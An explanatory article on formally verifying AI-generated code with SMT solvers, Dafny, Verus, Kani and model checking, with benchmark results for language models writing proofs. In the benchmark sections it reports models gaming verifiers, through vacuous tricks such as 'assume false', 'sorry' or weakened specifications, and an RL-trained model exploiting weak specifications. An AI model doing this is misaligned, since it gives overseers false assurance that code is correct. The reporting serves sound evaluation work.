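# Formal verification of AI-generated code and specifications: SMT solving, model checking and simulation before deployment

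## What is being proved, and about what?

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to establish that software or hardware has a precisely stated property. It covers every possible behavior within a defined model, according to Thoughtworks' *Formal verification*, while ordinary testing checks selected scenarios. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, and Amazon has used it on the designs of its distributed databases. Software automates much of the reasoning. An SMT solver determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data. A model checker explores the states of a simplified description of a system and tests properties on all of them. Deterministic simulation is a related technique that does not prove properties but has the advantage of running the real code. A single seed fixes the timing,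 scheduling and faults, so engineers can repeat any run exactly.

For decades, proofs about programs were too expensive for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make them mainstream by writing them. AI has also increased the need for them, because an agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a compiler and a test runner) can change a codebase faster than people can read the changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes) each engineer merged. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, and the load on each reviewer also doubled. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor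 of AI review tools. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones.

Some teams have responded by using gates, which are automatic checks that an artifact must pass before anyone deploys it. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog, describes agents working against such gates. How much assurance a pass gives depends on which things the check compared, and calling an artifact "verified" tends to obscure this.

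### Wish, specification, model and implementation

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number. Another expects [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. The English request fits both. The wish is what the person making the request had in mind, and it exists only in that person's head.

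The implementation is the code that runs. A language model typically answers this request with one line of Python that keeps one copy of each number. This is correct for the first person but not the second, and the code doesn't show which of them made the request.

A specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what a program must do. For a single function it is often a postcondition, a condition that the function's result must satisfy. Dafny and Verus, two systems for writing programs together with their proofs, mark postconditions with the keyword "ensures". Lahiri's postcondition for the second person's wish requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number occurring exactly once in the input appear in the result. This determines what happens to the 2, but not the order of the result or how many copies of a number it may contain.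 The lists [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4] both satisfy the postcondition, so a function that returned either one can still be proved to meet its specification.

The fourth thing is the model, a simplified formal description of a system's states and steps. (Neural networks are always called "language models" here to avoid confusion.) A function that cleans up a list hardly needs a model, since a verifier can reason about the function's code directly. But when engineers check whether two machines running the same service can both take the same job, much of the detail in the service's code is irrelevant. They therefore write down only the relevant states and steps, often in TLA+, a specification language designed by Leslie Lamport, and check that description instead.

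A proof links only some of these four. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof shows that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. The proof checker cannot determine whether the model represents the implementation, or whether the specification captures what people want. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) makes the same point about generated programs, whose proofs show correctness only relative to a formal contract and the assumptions behind it.

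The tool determines which link a proof supplies. In Dafny or Verus, the proof links the specification to the program text, with no separate model in between. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, likewise applies to its C code. These proofs still depend on a trusted base, meaning everything the proof relies on without proving it, such as the proof checker and the hardware. Checking a TLA+ description links the specification only to the model. Extending the result to the implementation requires a further argument for conformance, which is agreement between what the model allows and what the code does. Neither kind of proof shows that the specification matches the wish.

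In two recent projects, no proof connects the formal artifact to the code that runs. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, the proofs concern the specification, and nobody proved that the code, which ChatGPT wrote, follows it. Assertions that run alongside the program raise confidence, but they can detect a violation only on a path that some execution takes. *SWE-Proof* (2026) is a benchmark that asks language models to resolve real issues in Python projects with machine-checked proofs. Because each proof tool works in its own language, the proofs are about a formal artifact that stands for the Python code. No formal guarantee covers the correspondence between the two, either for the existing code or for the patch, so *SWE-Proof* tests it adversarially.

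Even after considering all four things, someone still has to choose which property to prove, because a valid proof of the wrong property is no help. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before a prover can start, someone must decide whether the proof should show that the queue never corrupts memory or that items leave in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations happen in one indivisible step.

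### Safety, liveness and counterexamples

For a single function, a postcondition may be all there is to check. A system that keeps running needs properties about how it changes over time. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines such properties precisely. A state is an assignment of values to variables. A run, which Lamport calls a behavior, is an infinite sequence of states; a system that halts is treated as repeating its last state forever. A property is true or false of each run, and a system has the property if it is true of every run the system allows.

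The simplest kind of property is an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach from its starting point. One example is "two threads are never in the critical section at once", where the critical section is a stretch of code that only one thread at a time may execute. Every invariant is a safety property, meaning a claim that something bad never happens. Wayne's *Safety and Liveness Properties* gives an example of a safety property that isn't an invariant: a traffic light must not go straight from green to red. This isn't an invariant because it takes two consecutive states, not one, to break the rule. A finite run can refute any safety property, because nothing that happens later can repair a violation such as the light's jump from green to red.

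A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every message reaches its recipient at least once. Only an infinite run in which a message never arrives can refute this, because after any finite run a missing message may still arrive. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. Lamport's *Liveness* gives the example "this finishes within a billion years", which is a safety property because after a billion years one would know whether it held.

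Termination is a liveness property, but a postcondition is a safety property, because a function that violates it returns a wrong result after finitely many steps. Proving the postcondition alone therefore doesn't show that the function ever returns.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Some questions about systems fall outside both classes. For example, whether an operator could always switch a machine off depends on what is possible, which cannot be determined from any single run.

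A system that does nothing can pass a check that covers safety but not liveness. Lamport points out that an algorithm trivially satisfies mutual exclusion if no process ever enters its critical section. Similarly, a payment service that never charges anyone meets the requirement that no one be charged twice.

When a check fails, the useful output is a counterexample, a concrete input, state or run that violates the property. For the duplicate-removing function, it would be a particular list. For a safety property of a larger system, it is a finite run that ends with the violation, and an engineer or an agent can follow it step by step. A counterexample to a liveness property has to be infinite, so tools look for a run that returns to an earlier state and can then repeat the same loop forever. Wayne calls this shape a lasso.

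### Some runs, all runs up to a size, all runs

The strength of a check depends on how many cases it covers. Lahiri distinguishes testing, which compares a program with its specification on finitely many inputs, from proof, which covers all possible inputs. A bounded check falls between the two because it covers every case up to some size.

For the duplicate-removing function, a test suite might try a dozen lists. A bounded check might try all 111,111 lists of at most five whole numbers from 0 to 9. That would expose nearly any ordinary mistake, but it would miss a fault that appears only when the list outgrows a buffer of a thousand entries. A proof covers lists of every length, but its guarantee holds only if its stated assumptions are true, for example that the machine has enough memory and that the compiler translates the program faithfully.

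In a system with several machines or threads, the cases to cover include the possible orders of events as well as the inputs. A test covers only the order that occurs when it runs. A bounded check might cover every order in which two workers can take up to twenty steps, while a proof might cover any number of workers taking steps forever. Whether a search counts as a proof or a bounded check depends on the claim. If a model has two workers and finitely many states, searching every state proves the property for that model, but the same search is only a bounded check for a real service that can have any number of workers.

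No tool can correctly decide every property of every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, is undecidable unless it holds of all programs or of none. This follows from the halting problem, the fact that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a tool could always decide whether a function ever returns a list with a repeated number. Take any program P, and write a function that first runs P and then returns [1, 1]. This function returns such a list exactly when P stops, so the tool would have solved the halting problem.

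Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, but people regularly prove particular programs correct. Every practical tool for doing so has limitations. Some accept only finite models or stop at a bound; others need hints from the programmer, may return "unknown", or may not finish in a reasonable time.

### A queue that leases one job

One small example can illustrate all the kinds of check. A queue holds a single job, such as charging a customer's card, and two workers, A and B, are available to do it. A worker might crash and lose the job, so the queue grants only a lease, which gives the worker the job for a limited time. If the time runs out, the queue may offer the job to the other worker.

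Engineers have run into the weakness of this arrangement many times. Kleppmann (2016) describes a client that takes out a lock with a timeout, then stalls until the lock expires, for example because its language runtime has paused it to reclaim memory. The client can then corrupt the data the lock was meant to protect. A poorly chosen timeout can cause a similar overlap in a commercial queue. In an example from AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS*, a job needs ten seconds but the timeout is two, so a second consumer receives the job while the first is still working on it.

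In the model of the leased job, "owner" records who holds the lease according to the queue: none, A or B. "Done" counts how many times a worker has committed the job, or recorded it as finished. Each worker also has a belief, a flag in its own memory that is true when the worker treats itself as holding the lease. At the start, the owner is none, done is 0 and both beliefs are false. The system then moves by the following steps, where w stands for either worker.

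| Step | When it can happen | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire by w | Owner is none and done = 0 | Owner becomes w; w's belief becomes true |
| Expire | Owner is A or B | Owner becomes none; both beliefs stay as they are |
| Commit by w, first version | w's belief is true | Done goes up by 1; owner becomes none, whoever it was; w's belief becomes false |
| Commit by w, repaired version | Owner is w | Done goes up by 1; owner becomes none |

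The two versions of the system differ in Commit. In the first version, a worker can commit if its own flag is set. In the repaired version, it can commit only if the queue's record lists it as the owner. No step uses the workers' flags any longer, so the state contains only the owner and the count. Real systems use a more elaborate form of the same idea. The documentation of etcd, a data store that distributed systems use for coordination, recommends that the shared resource itself validate each request, using a token or version number sent by the client.

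The safety property is that done ≤ 1 in every reachable state. "No job is committed twice" is naturally a claim about a whole run, since the two commits could be far apart, but keeping a count of commits in the state turns it into an invariant, which is easier to check. The liveness property is that done = 1 in at least one state of every run. Both properties are necessary, because a run in which nobody ever commits satisfies the safety property, and a run in which the count reaches 1 and then 2 satisfies the liveness property.

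The model contains no clock, so Expire can happen at any moment while someone holds the lease. Lamport recommends treating timeouts this way, on the grounds that the exact moment of a timeout generally affects a system's performance rather than its correctness. The model also makes each step indivisible, so in the repaired version nothing can happen between looking up the owner and increasing the count. An implementation might do those as two separate database operations over a network. The count also records only commits, not the card charges that the customer cares about.

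## What can an SMT solver prove about code and specifications?

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy a formula, and the "theories" are the rules for each kind of data in it, such as numbers or arrays. Dafny and Verus turn questions about programs into such formulas and pass them to a solver, usually Z3 from Microsoft Research.

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which handles only true and false, with separate procedures that handle the data. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, illustrates this with the formula (x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0. The SAT solver assigns true or false to each of the three comparisons, ignoring what they mean. The last one has to be true. Suppose the SAT solver also sets the other two to true. The arithmetic procedure then detects that two positive numbers cannot have a negative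 sum, and it returns a new rule: x > 0 and y > 0 are not both true. The SAT solver backs up and makes y > 0 false. Now the arithmetic has a solution, such as x = 1 and y = −2, and the search ends. For other formulas, the rules accumulate until no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula and all the rules, which proves that no solution exists.

The arithmetic procedure, which handles sums and comparisons, is typically the simplex algorithm from linear programming. For arrays, *SMT Solving and Z3* describes a reduction to rules about equality: reading a position just after writing to it gives the new value, and reading any other position gives the old one. For machine integers, which have a fixed number of bits, Z3 uses "bit-blasting", which represents each bit as a true/false variable and each operation as a logical circuit, like the adder in a processor. The SAT solver can then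 solve the resulting formula.

To prove a claim, a verifier asks the solver for a counterexample. If the assumptions A ought to guarantee the conclusion C, the verifier sends the formula "A and not C". There are three possible answers:

- "Sat" (satisfiable) means that the solver found values for which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails.
- "Unsat" means that no such values exist, so C follows from A in every case.
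- "Unknown" means that the solver gave up, which proves nothing either way.

Anyone can confirm a "sat" answer by putting the solver's values into the formula. An "unsat" answer is harder to confirm. Some solvers can write a proof of it, but *Sundance* (Shah, Jones et al., 2026) points out that program verifiers don't check those proofs.

### The midpoint of two integers

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. The obvious way to compute the midpoint of two positions, lo and hi, is mid = (lo + hi)/2. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that this line was wrong in the binary search Bloch had written for Java's standard library, where the bug had gone unnoticed for about nine years. A textbook program by Jon Bentley had the same bug, although Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it.

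A signed 32-bit integer can be at most 2^31 − 1, and in Java a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. Suppose the assumption is 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi and the desired conclusion is that mid lies between lo and hi. The verifier sends this formula, with all arithmetic in 32 bits:

0 ≤ lo ∧ lo ≤ hi ∧ mid = (lo + hi)/2 ∧ ¬(lo ≤ mid ∧ mid ≤ hi)

The answer is "sat", and the solver can return lo = 1 and hi = 2^31 − 1. Their sum, 2^31, is one too large and wraps around to −2^31. Half of that is −1,073,741,824, which is not a valid array index. A solver may also return other counterexamples. The documentation of SBV, a Haskell library that calls SMT solvers, shows the same function failing when lo and hi are both 2^31 − 1, which gives a midpoint of −1.

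The usual fix is mid = lo + (hi − lo)/2. Since 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the difference fits in 32 bits, and adding half of it to lo cannot exceed hi. For this version, SBV reports no overflow and proves that the result equals the midpoint computed with 64-bit integers. The proof covers about 2.3 × 10^18 pairs of lo and hi, which would take more than seventy years to test at a billion pairs per second.

The proof depends on the assumption that lo is not negative. If lo = −1 and hi = 2^31 − 1, for instance, the difference overflows and the repaired line also fails. The proof depends just as much on the formula using the machine's arithmetic. With integers of unlimited size, the original line is correct and the solver would return "unsat". Bentley had described the line as taking the average and rounding down, which is true of unlimited integers but not of 32-bit ones.

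### Contracts and loop invariants in Dafny and Verus

In Dafny, the midpoint function and its specification look like this:

```
method Midpoint(lo: int, hi: int) returns (mid: int)
  requires 0 <= lo <= hi
  ensures lo <= mid <= hi
{
  mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
}
```

The "requires" line is a precondition, which every caller must meet, and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. Dafny checks that the body guarantees the postcondition whenever the precondition holds. It also checks that verified callers meet the precondition. Dafny's "int" type has no upper limit, so this method would also pass with (lo + hi)/2. Verus works on Rust code with fixed-size integers and requires a proof that no operation overflows.

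When Dafny checks a caller, it uses only the contract of the called method and ignores the body. Dafny's tutorial demonstrates this with an absolute-value method whose postcondition states only that the result is not negative. Dafny cannot prove that this method returns 3 for an input of 3, although it does, because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same postcondition. Ignoring the body keeps each query small, but callers can't rely on anything the postcondition leaves out.

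Loops need something more, because a formula has a fixed length and a loop can run any number of times. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first iteration and after every iteration. Shah and colleagues give the example of a Verus function that goes through a list a and returns a number ub that is at least as large as every element. The invariant is that, before iteration i, ub is at least as large as each of the elements before position i. Verus turns this into three queries, which check that

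1. the invariant holds when the loop starts,
2. each iteration preserves it, and
3. it implies the postcondition when the loop ends.

For the second query, the solver may assume that the invariant holds before iteration i and that the new ub is the larger of the old ub and a[i]. The negated conclusion is that some position j, no later than i, holds an element larger than the new ub. If j comes before i, the invariant gives a[j] ≤ old ub ≤ new ub. Otherwise j = i, and a[i] ≤ new ub by definition. Both cases contradict the negated conclusion, so the solver returns "unsat". The SAT solver splits the cases, and the arithmetic procedure derives j = i. The actual query is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds general facts about vectors and other standard types.

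An invariant can be true and still not help the proof. Verus' *Loops and invariants* warns against invariants too weak to imply the postcondition and those too strong for the loop to maintain. For a loop that counts idx up to n, the invariant idx < n is too strong because idx equals n after the last iteration, so the invariant should be idx ≤ n.

*Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* notes that finding loop invariants is undecidable, so no algorithm can find a suitable one for every loop. A person or an agent often has to propose an invariant, which the solver then checks. The solver can verify many small programs without this help. A post on Dafny's blog reports that 243 of 326 test programs still passed with all such hints removed. One program that does need a hint computes an integer square root by increasing r for as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. Dafny rejects it until someone adds the invariant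 r² ≤ N, even though the code and its postcondition are already correct.

The three queries also don't show that the loop ends. Dafny and Verus prove this with a "decreases" clause, which names a quantity that gets smaller in every iteration and cannot fall forever. In a binary search, this quantity can be hi − lo.

Once all of these queries pass, the code meets its contract for every input that satisfies the precondition. The proof does not cover a call from unverified code that passes lo = −1, or any property outside the contract. In the example from Shah and colleagues, a function that always returned the largest 32-bit integer would also satisfy the postcondition.

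### Unrolling loops in Kani

Kani, a Rust checker developed at Amazon Web Services, can start without any invariants. The user writes a harness, a short function like a unit test, except that each input stands for every value of its type. Kani then replaces each loop with a limited number of copies of its body. Diffblue's *CProver manual*, which documents the engine inside Kani, gives an example in which the engine nests five copies of the body and, after the last copy, asserts that the loop would not continue. The resulting program has no loops, so the engine can translate it into a single formula that is satisfiable exactly when some assertion can fail. If every assertion passes, including the one about the bound, five copies were enough for every input to the harness, and the bounded check amounts to a proof.

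Kani automatically checks for arithmetic overflow, out-of-range array access and other common errors. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) report in *Kani* that the tool found eleven bugs in industrial projects that testing and fuzzing (running code on large numbers of generated inputs) had missed. A project to verify the Rust standard library runs more than 16,000 harnesses on every code change.

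Unrolling can take too long even when a sufficient bound is known. Delmas and colleagues describe a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers in Firecracker, the software that runs virtual machines for AWS Lambda. Its loop never needs more than 93 iterations, so they set the bound to 94, but the check had not finished after an hour. They then gave Kani a loop invariant, and it completed the proof in 0.54 seconds. However, the postcondition in this proof states only that the result is positive, which would be true even of a function that always returned 1. The natural postcondition is that the result divides both inputs. The invariant implies this, but Z3 could not prove the implication automatically, so they used the weaker postcondition.

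Kani's guarantees also depend on the harness. Kani does not check inputs that the harness's assumptions exclude. If an assumption can never be true, it excludes every input, so every assertion passes vacuously, regardless of what the code does.

Proving termination is optional when Kani uses an invariant instead of unrolling a loop. Kani's *Loop Contracts* gives the example of a loop that runs forever without changing anything. An assertion after the loop passes, although no execution reaches it. The same guide includes a proof that a binary search stays within the array's bounds and terminates. The proof doesn't establish that the search finds the target value, since the example has no postcondition and doesn't require the array to be sorted.

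### Inductive invariants for the leased job

The same method works for the model of the leased job, because a system that takes one step after another resembles a loop. Let s be the state before a step and s′ the state after it. To show that a condition Inv holds in every reachable state, the solver has to answer "unsat" to two queries:

Init(s) ∧ ¬Inv(s)

Inv(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) ∧ ¬Inv(s′)

The solver first checks whether the system can start in a state that violates Inv. It then checks whether a single step can lead from a state that satisfies Inv to one that violates it. If neither is possible, Inv is an inductive invariant and holds after any number of steps.

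For the lease, Inv starts as just the safety property, done ≤ 1. The starting state has done = 0, so the first query returns "unsat" for both versions of the system.

In the first version, where a worker can commit if its own flag is set, the second query is "sat". The solver can return a state in which done = 1, nobody owns the lease and A's flag is still true. If A commits, done becomes 2. The system can really get into this state:

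1. A acquires the lease and stalls.
2. The lease expires.
3. B acquires the lease.
4. B commits the job, so done = 1.
5. A resumes and commits it again, so done = 2.

The query produces only the last step of this run. A query for the whole run can use five copies of Step in sequence, require the first to begin in the starting state, and check for done > 1 at the end. Kani unrolls loops in the same way. With four copies the answer is "unsat", because two commits require two acquisitions with an expiry between them, which is five steps in total.

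In the repaired version, a worker can commit only if the queue's record lists it as the owner. The second query is still "sat". The solver can now return a state with owner = A and done = 1, from which a commit by A gives done = 2. But the repaired system never reaches the returned state, because a worker can acquire the lease only while done = 0, and a commit removes the owner as it raises done to 1. The solver can return the state because it satisfies done ≤ 1 and the query doesn't require s to be reachable.

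The remedy is to add this missing fact to the invariant:

done ≤ 1, and if there is an owner, done = 0

Now every step preserves the invariant. Acquire requires done = 0 and leaves it unchanged. Expire removes the owner and doesn't change done. Commit requires an owner, so done must be 0 beforehand, and the step leaves done at 1 with no owner. The second query is "unsat", and the repaired system can never commit the job twice. The argument doesn't depend on there being two workers, so the same invariant works for any number.

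Both versions failed the query for done ≤ 1, but only the first had a bug. A failed query can therefore mean either that the system is wrong or that the invariant is too weak. Strengthening the invariant could not have made the proof succeed for the first version, because that system can reach done = 2. In the repaired version, an agent that mistook the counterexample for a bug would start changing a correct design. Searching for a run from the starting state that violates done ≤ 1 can confirm a bug if it finds one, but a search limited to twenty steps cannot rule out a violation at a later step.

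The query also cannot prove the liveness property that some worker eventually commits the job. It checks one step at a time, and a run can violate a liveness property without containing a bad step. In the repaired version, A can forever repeat the cycle of acquiring the lease and losing it when it expires. Every state in that run satisfies the invariant, but done remains 0.

A decreasing quantity, as used for loops, doesn't work here either, since Acquire followed by Expire returns the system to the state it was in before. It would work if the lease could expire only a limited number of times. Suppose the state also records k, the number of expiries still allowed, and consider this quantity:

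2k + (1 if there is no owner) + (2 if done = 0)

Given the invariant, every step reduces the quantity by exactly 1, which the solver can confirm with another one-step query. The system must therefore eventually reach a state where no step is possible. This cannot happen while done = 0, because some worker can always acquire the lease or commit. This proves that the job gets done, provided the system keeps taking steps whenever it can. A real queue may not limit the number of expiries, in which case the proof needs some other assumption to rule out the endless cycle.

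### Undecidable formulas, timeouts and unstable queries

The queries for the lease are tiny, and a solver answers them almost instantly. Other queries may never get an answer. When a formula multiplies integer variables of unlimited size, no algorithm can always determine whether it has a solution. Formulas that multiply real numbers are decidable, and Z3 has a dedicated engine for them. Formulas over fixed-size integers are also decidable, because the integers have finitely many values, but the search can still take far too long, as with the greatest common divisor. Bjørner and colleagues say that the 256-bit numbers in blockchain programs strain Z3's bit-blasting.

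Statements about "every x" cause much of the trouble in program verification, because the solver has to choose which values of x to try. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three facts: f(x + 1) > f(x) for every x, f(0) > 0, and f(3) < 0. The solver starts from f(0) and tries x = 0, which introduces f(1). It then tries x = 1 and x = 2, which yields f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0 and contradicts the third fact. Without the third fact, there would be no contradiction, and the solver could go on to f(4), f(5) and so on forever. Verifiers therefore limit the length of such chains, and a solver that reaches the limit without finding a contradiction returns "unknown".

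Cebeci and colleagues found that a solver's count of a chain's length could depend on the order in which it explored the formula. If a term could be reached by both a short route and a long one, the solver might count either. An edit that preserved the formula's meaning, such as renaming a variable, could then turn "unsat" into "unknown". Their correction has been part of Z3 since version 5.0. They tested it on 55 queries, mostly from Dafny projects and from a collection known for instability, running each in 100 equivalent forms. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but 1,779 of the 5,500 runs still exceeded the 60-second limit, only slightly fewer than the 1,813 before the change.

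Reordering a query can by itself greatly change its running time. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran the solvers Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 reordered versions of queries from three sources. They counted a query as unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if only some of its versions finished within the time limit. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the source and the solver. In Z3, 29% of difficult queries from bounded model checking were unstable. Some queries took nearly sixteen minutes in their original order and almost no time in another.

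This instability won't let incorrect code through a gate that treats "unknown" and timeouts as failures, but it will sometimes make the gate reject correct code. A proof that passed yesterday can fail after someone renames a variable, and a timeout gives an engineer or agent no counterexample to help find the cause.

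## How often do language models produce code with a valid proof?

Published success rates for language models that write proofs about code range from about 2% to 96%. Much of that variation arises because people often quote scores for three different tasks side by side.

Tasks differ in how much the language model has to write. One example is the integer square root program, which Dafny rejects until someone adds a loop invariant. Its postcondition for the result r is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². In the easiest task, restoring hints, the model receives the finished program and its specification and puts back the proof hints that someone has deleted, here the loop invariant r² ≤ N. In a harder task, which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) named "vericoding" in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, the model receives only the specification and writes both the code and the proof. In an end-to-end task,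 the model receives a request such as "find the square root of N, rounded down" and has to write the specification, the code and the proof.

A verifier can automatically grade restored hints and vericoding, as long as nobody changes the specification. End-to-end tasks need a further test because the model also writes the specification, which may be too weak. For example, a model asked to compute the integer square root of N could choose r² ≤ N as the only postcondition, return 0 for every N, and prove that correct.

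### Error messages and repeated attempts

Language models rarely get a proof right on the first try, so most systems run them in a loop with the verifier. In Bursuc and colleagues' version, the prompt contains the specification and marked gaps for the code and the proof. A script inserts the model's output into the gaps, searches it for known ways of cheating, and runs the verifier. If anything fails, the next prompt contains the failed file and the error messages. The model gets five attempts on most tasks.

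The first attempt at the square root might contain the right loop but no invariant. Dafny would report that it could not prove r² ≤ N and point to the line. The next attempt could add the invariant and pass. As with the leased job, the message doesn't show whether the code is wrong or a hint is missing, so the language model has to work out which.

The search for cheating is necessary because the quickest way to satisfy a verifier is often to avoid proving the original specification. In Dafny, the line "assume false" makes everything after it provable. In Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program checks proof steps supplied by the author, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. A language model could also replace the postcondition with "ensures true". The script rejects the first two, and it can prevent the third by not letting the model edit the specification.

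*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer loop of up to twenty attempts. Each new attempt starts from the previous one, the feedback on it, and running notes on lessons from earlier attempts. A script checks that the original "requires" and "ensures" clauses are still present and looks for commands that bypass the proof. Dafny then checks the file, and a second language model looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. The script allows new clauses because helper methods need their own contracts, so it would miss an added "requires false" on the main method, which would make the proof vacuous. Catching that depends on the second language model and on the benchmark's rule against altering the given specification.

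The loop made a large difference on DafnyBench, a collection of 782 programs with their hints removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored enough hints to verify 68.5% of the programs in a single attempt and 92.7% in the loop. GPT-5.5 went from 54.6% to 88.9%. Most of the improvement came within the first five attempts. However, the loop allowed up to twenty attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the error messages and how much from trying again.

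### The vericoding benchmark of September 2025

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean). The sources included older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and documentation for the numerical library NumPy. The team used language models to translate many specifications from one language into another, and discarded those that failed quality checks. They then tested nine language models on the rest.

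| Language | Specifications tested | Solved by at least one language model | Best single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The commonly quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine language models solved it. A team could reach such rates by running all nine on each task and keeping any answer the verifier accepts, but no single model came close. The Lean row leaves out 4,006 specifications from one source, which Bursuc and colleagues reported separately because they were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions.

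One task asks for a function that adds two numbers stored as lists of bits, with the smallest bit first. The list [1, 1] stands for 3 and [1, 0, 1] for 5, so the function should return a list that stands for 8, such as [0, 0, 0, 1]. The postcondition requires that the result contain only zeros and ones and that its value equal the sum. The code is addition with carrying, as children learn it at school. To prove it correct, the language model also needs an invariant like this one, which holds after the loop has handled i positions:

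value of the result so far + carry × 2^i = value of the first i bits of both inputs, added together

The verifier must then prove that each step preserves the equation, which requires facts about powers of two and about how appending a bit changes a list's value. Bursuc and colleagues found that language models easily wrote implementations but struggled with this proof. Even with ten attempts instead of five, the pooled rate on the 62 tasks of this kind was 48.4% in Dafny, 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus.

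The gap between Dafny and Verus probably comes in part from integer overflow, which only the Verus proofs have to rule out. Verus is also newer, so language models have seen less of it in training. In Lean, the author has to supply more of the proof, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the Lean code in language models' training data was mainly mathematics. A person writing Lean sees what remains to be proved after every step, but the language models in this test got that information only between attempts.

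Some of the passing proofs were for easier specifications than the ones intended. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. The solutions were still valid for the specifications as written.

The benchmark's paper also retested DafnyBench. In June 2024, the best published result was 68%, from Claude 3 Opus. By 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%, and the pooled rate was 96%. Breen and colleagues later achieved 92.7%, between three and four percentage points above the previous year's best single result.

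### Contest problems and programs with several parts

Scores on DafnyBench have little room left to improve, so Breen and colleagues made a harder benchmark for vericoding. They translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny and gave the language model each problem's description and formal specification. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt. The AxDafny loop solved 56.4%, including 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones.

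They then compiled the verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the contests' original tests. Of 127 verified programs, 38 passed. The other 89 all ran out of time or memory rather than giving a wrong answer, because the specifications define the correct result but generally don't limit running time. A program that tries every possibility is often easier to prove correct than a more efficient one. The Python code that Dafny generates is also slow, so some of these programs might have passed in another language.

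*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model, rewarding it when the Dafny verifier accepted its program. The share of programs that verified rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then examined the programs and found that the model was exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Someone therefore needs to read the solutions to tell whether a rising verification rate reflects real progress. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the method changed, the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from exploiting weak specifications.

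Most of these tasks involve a single function, but real programs have many. A proof about one function can rely only on the contracts of the functions it calls, so it can fail even when those functions are verified. For example, one agent writes a sorting function and proves that its result is in ascending order. A second agent writes a function that sorts a list and returns the middle element as the median. The second proof fails because the sorting function's contract doesn't include a guarantee that the result contains the same elements as the input, although the code does preserve them. Someone has to strengthen that contract and prove it again, and in a large program such a change can require changes to many other functions.

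The vericoding benchmark contains some tasks of this kind. One is to write functions that insert and remove elements in a heap, and to prove that removing all of them in turn produces a sorted list. Breen and colleagues also mention DafnyComp, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether language models can write specifications and hints across several Dafny programs. To test repository-scale work, Tan built Dalek-Bench from the verification of a Rust cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses, and describes the preliminary results as weak. On smaller Lean tasks, breaking proofs into subgoals and revising them separately raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2% with the same language model.

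### Why 96% and 5% can both be right

VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark, includes end-to-end tasks in which a model writes the specification, program and proof. GPT-5.5 produced acceptable versions of all three for 5.51% of the problems taken from the practice site LeetCode, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 1.88%.

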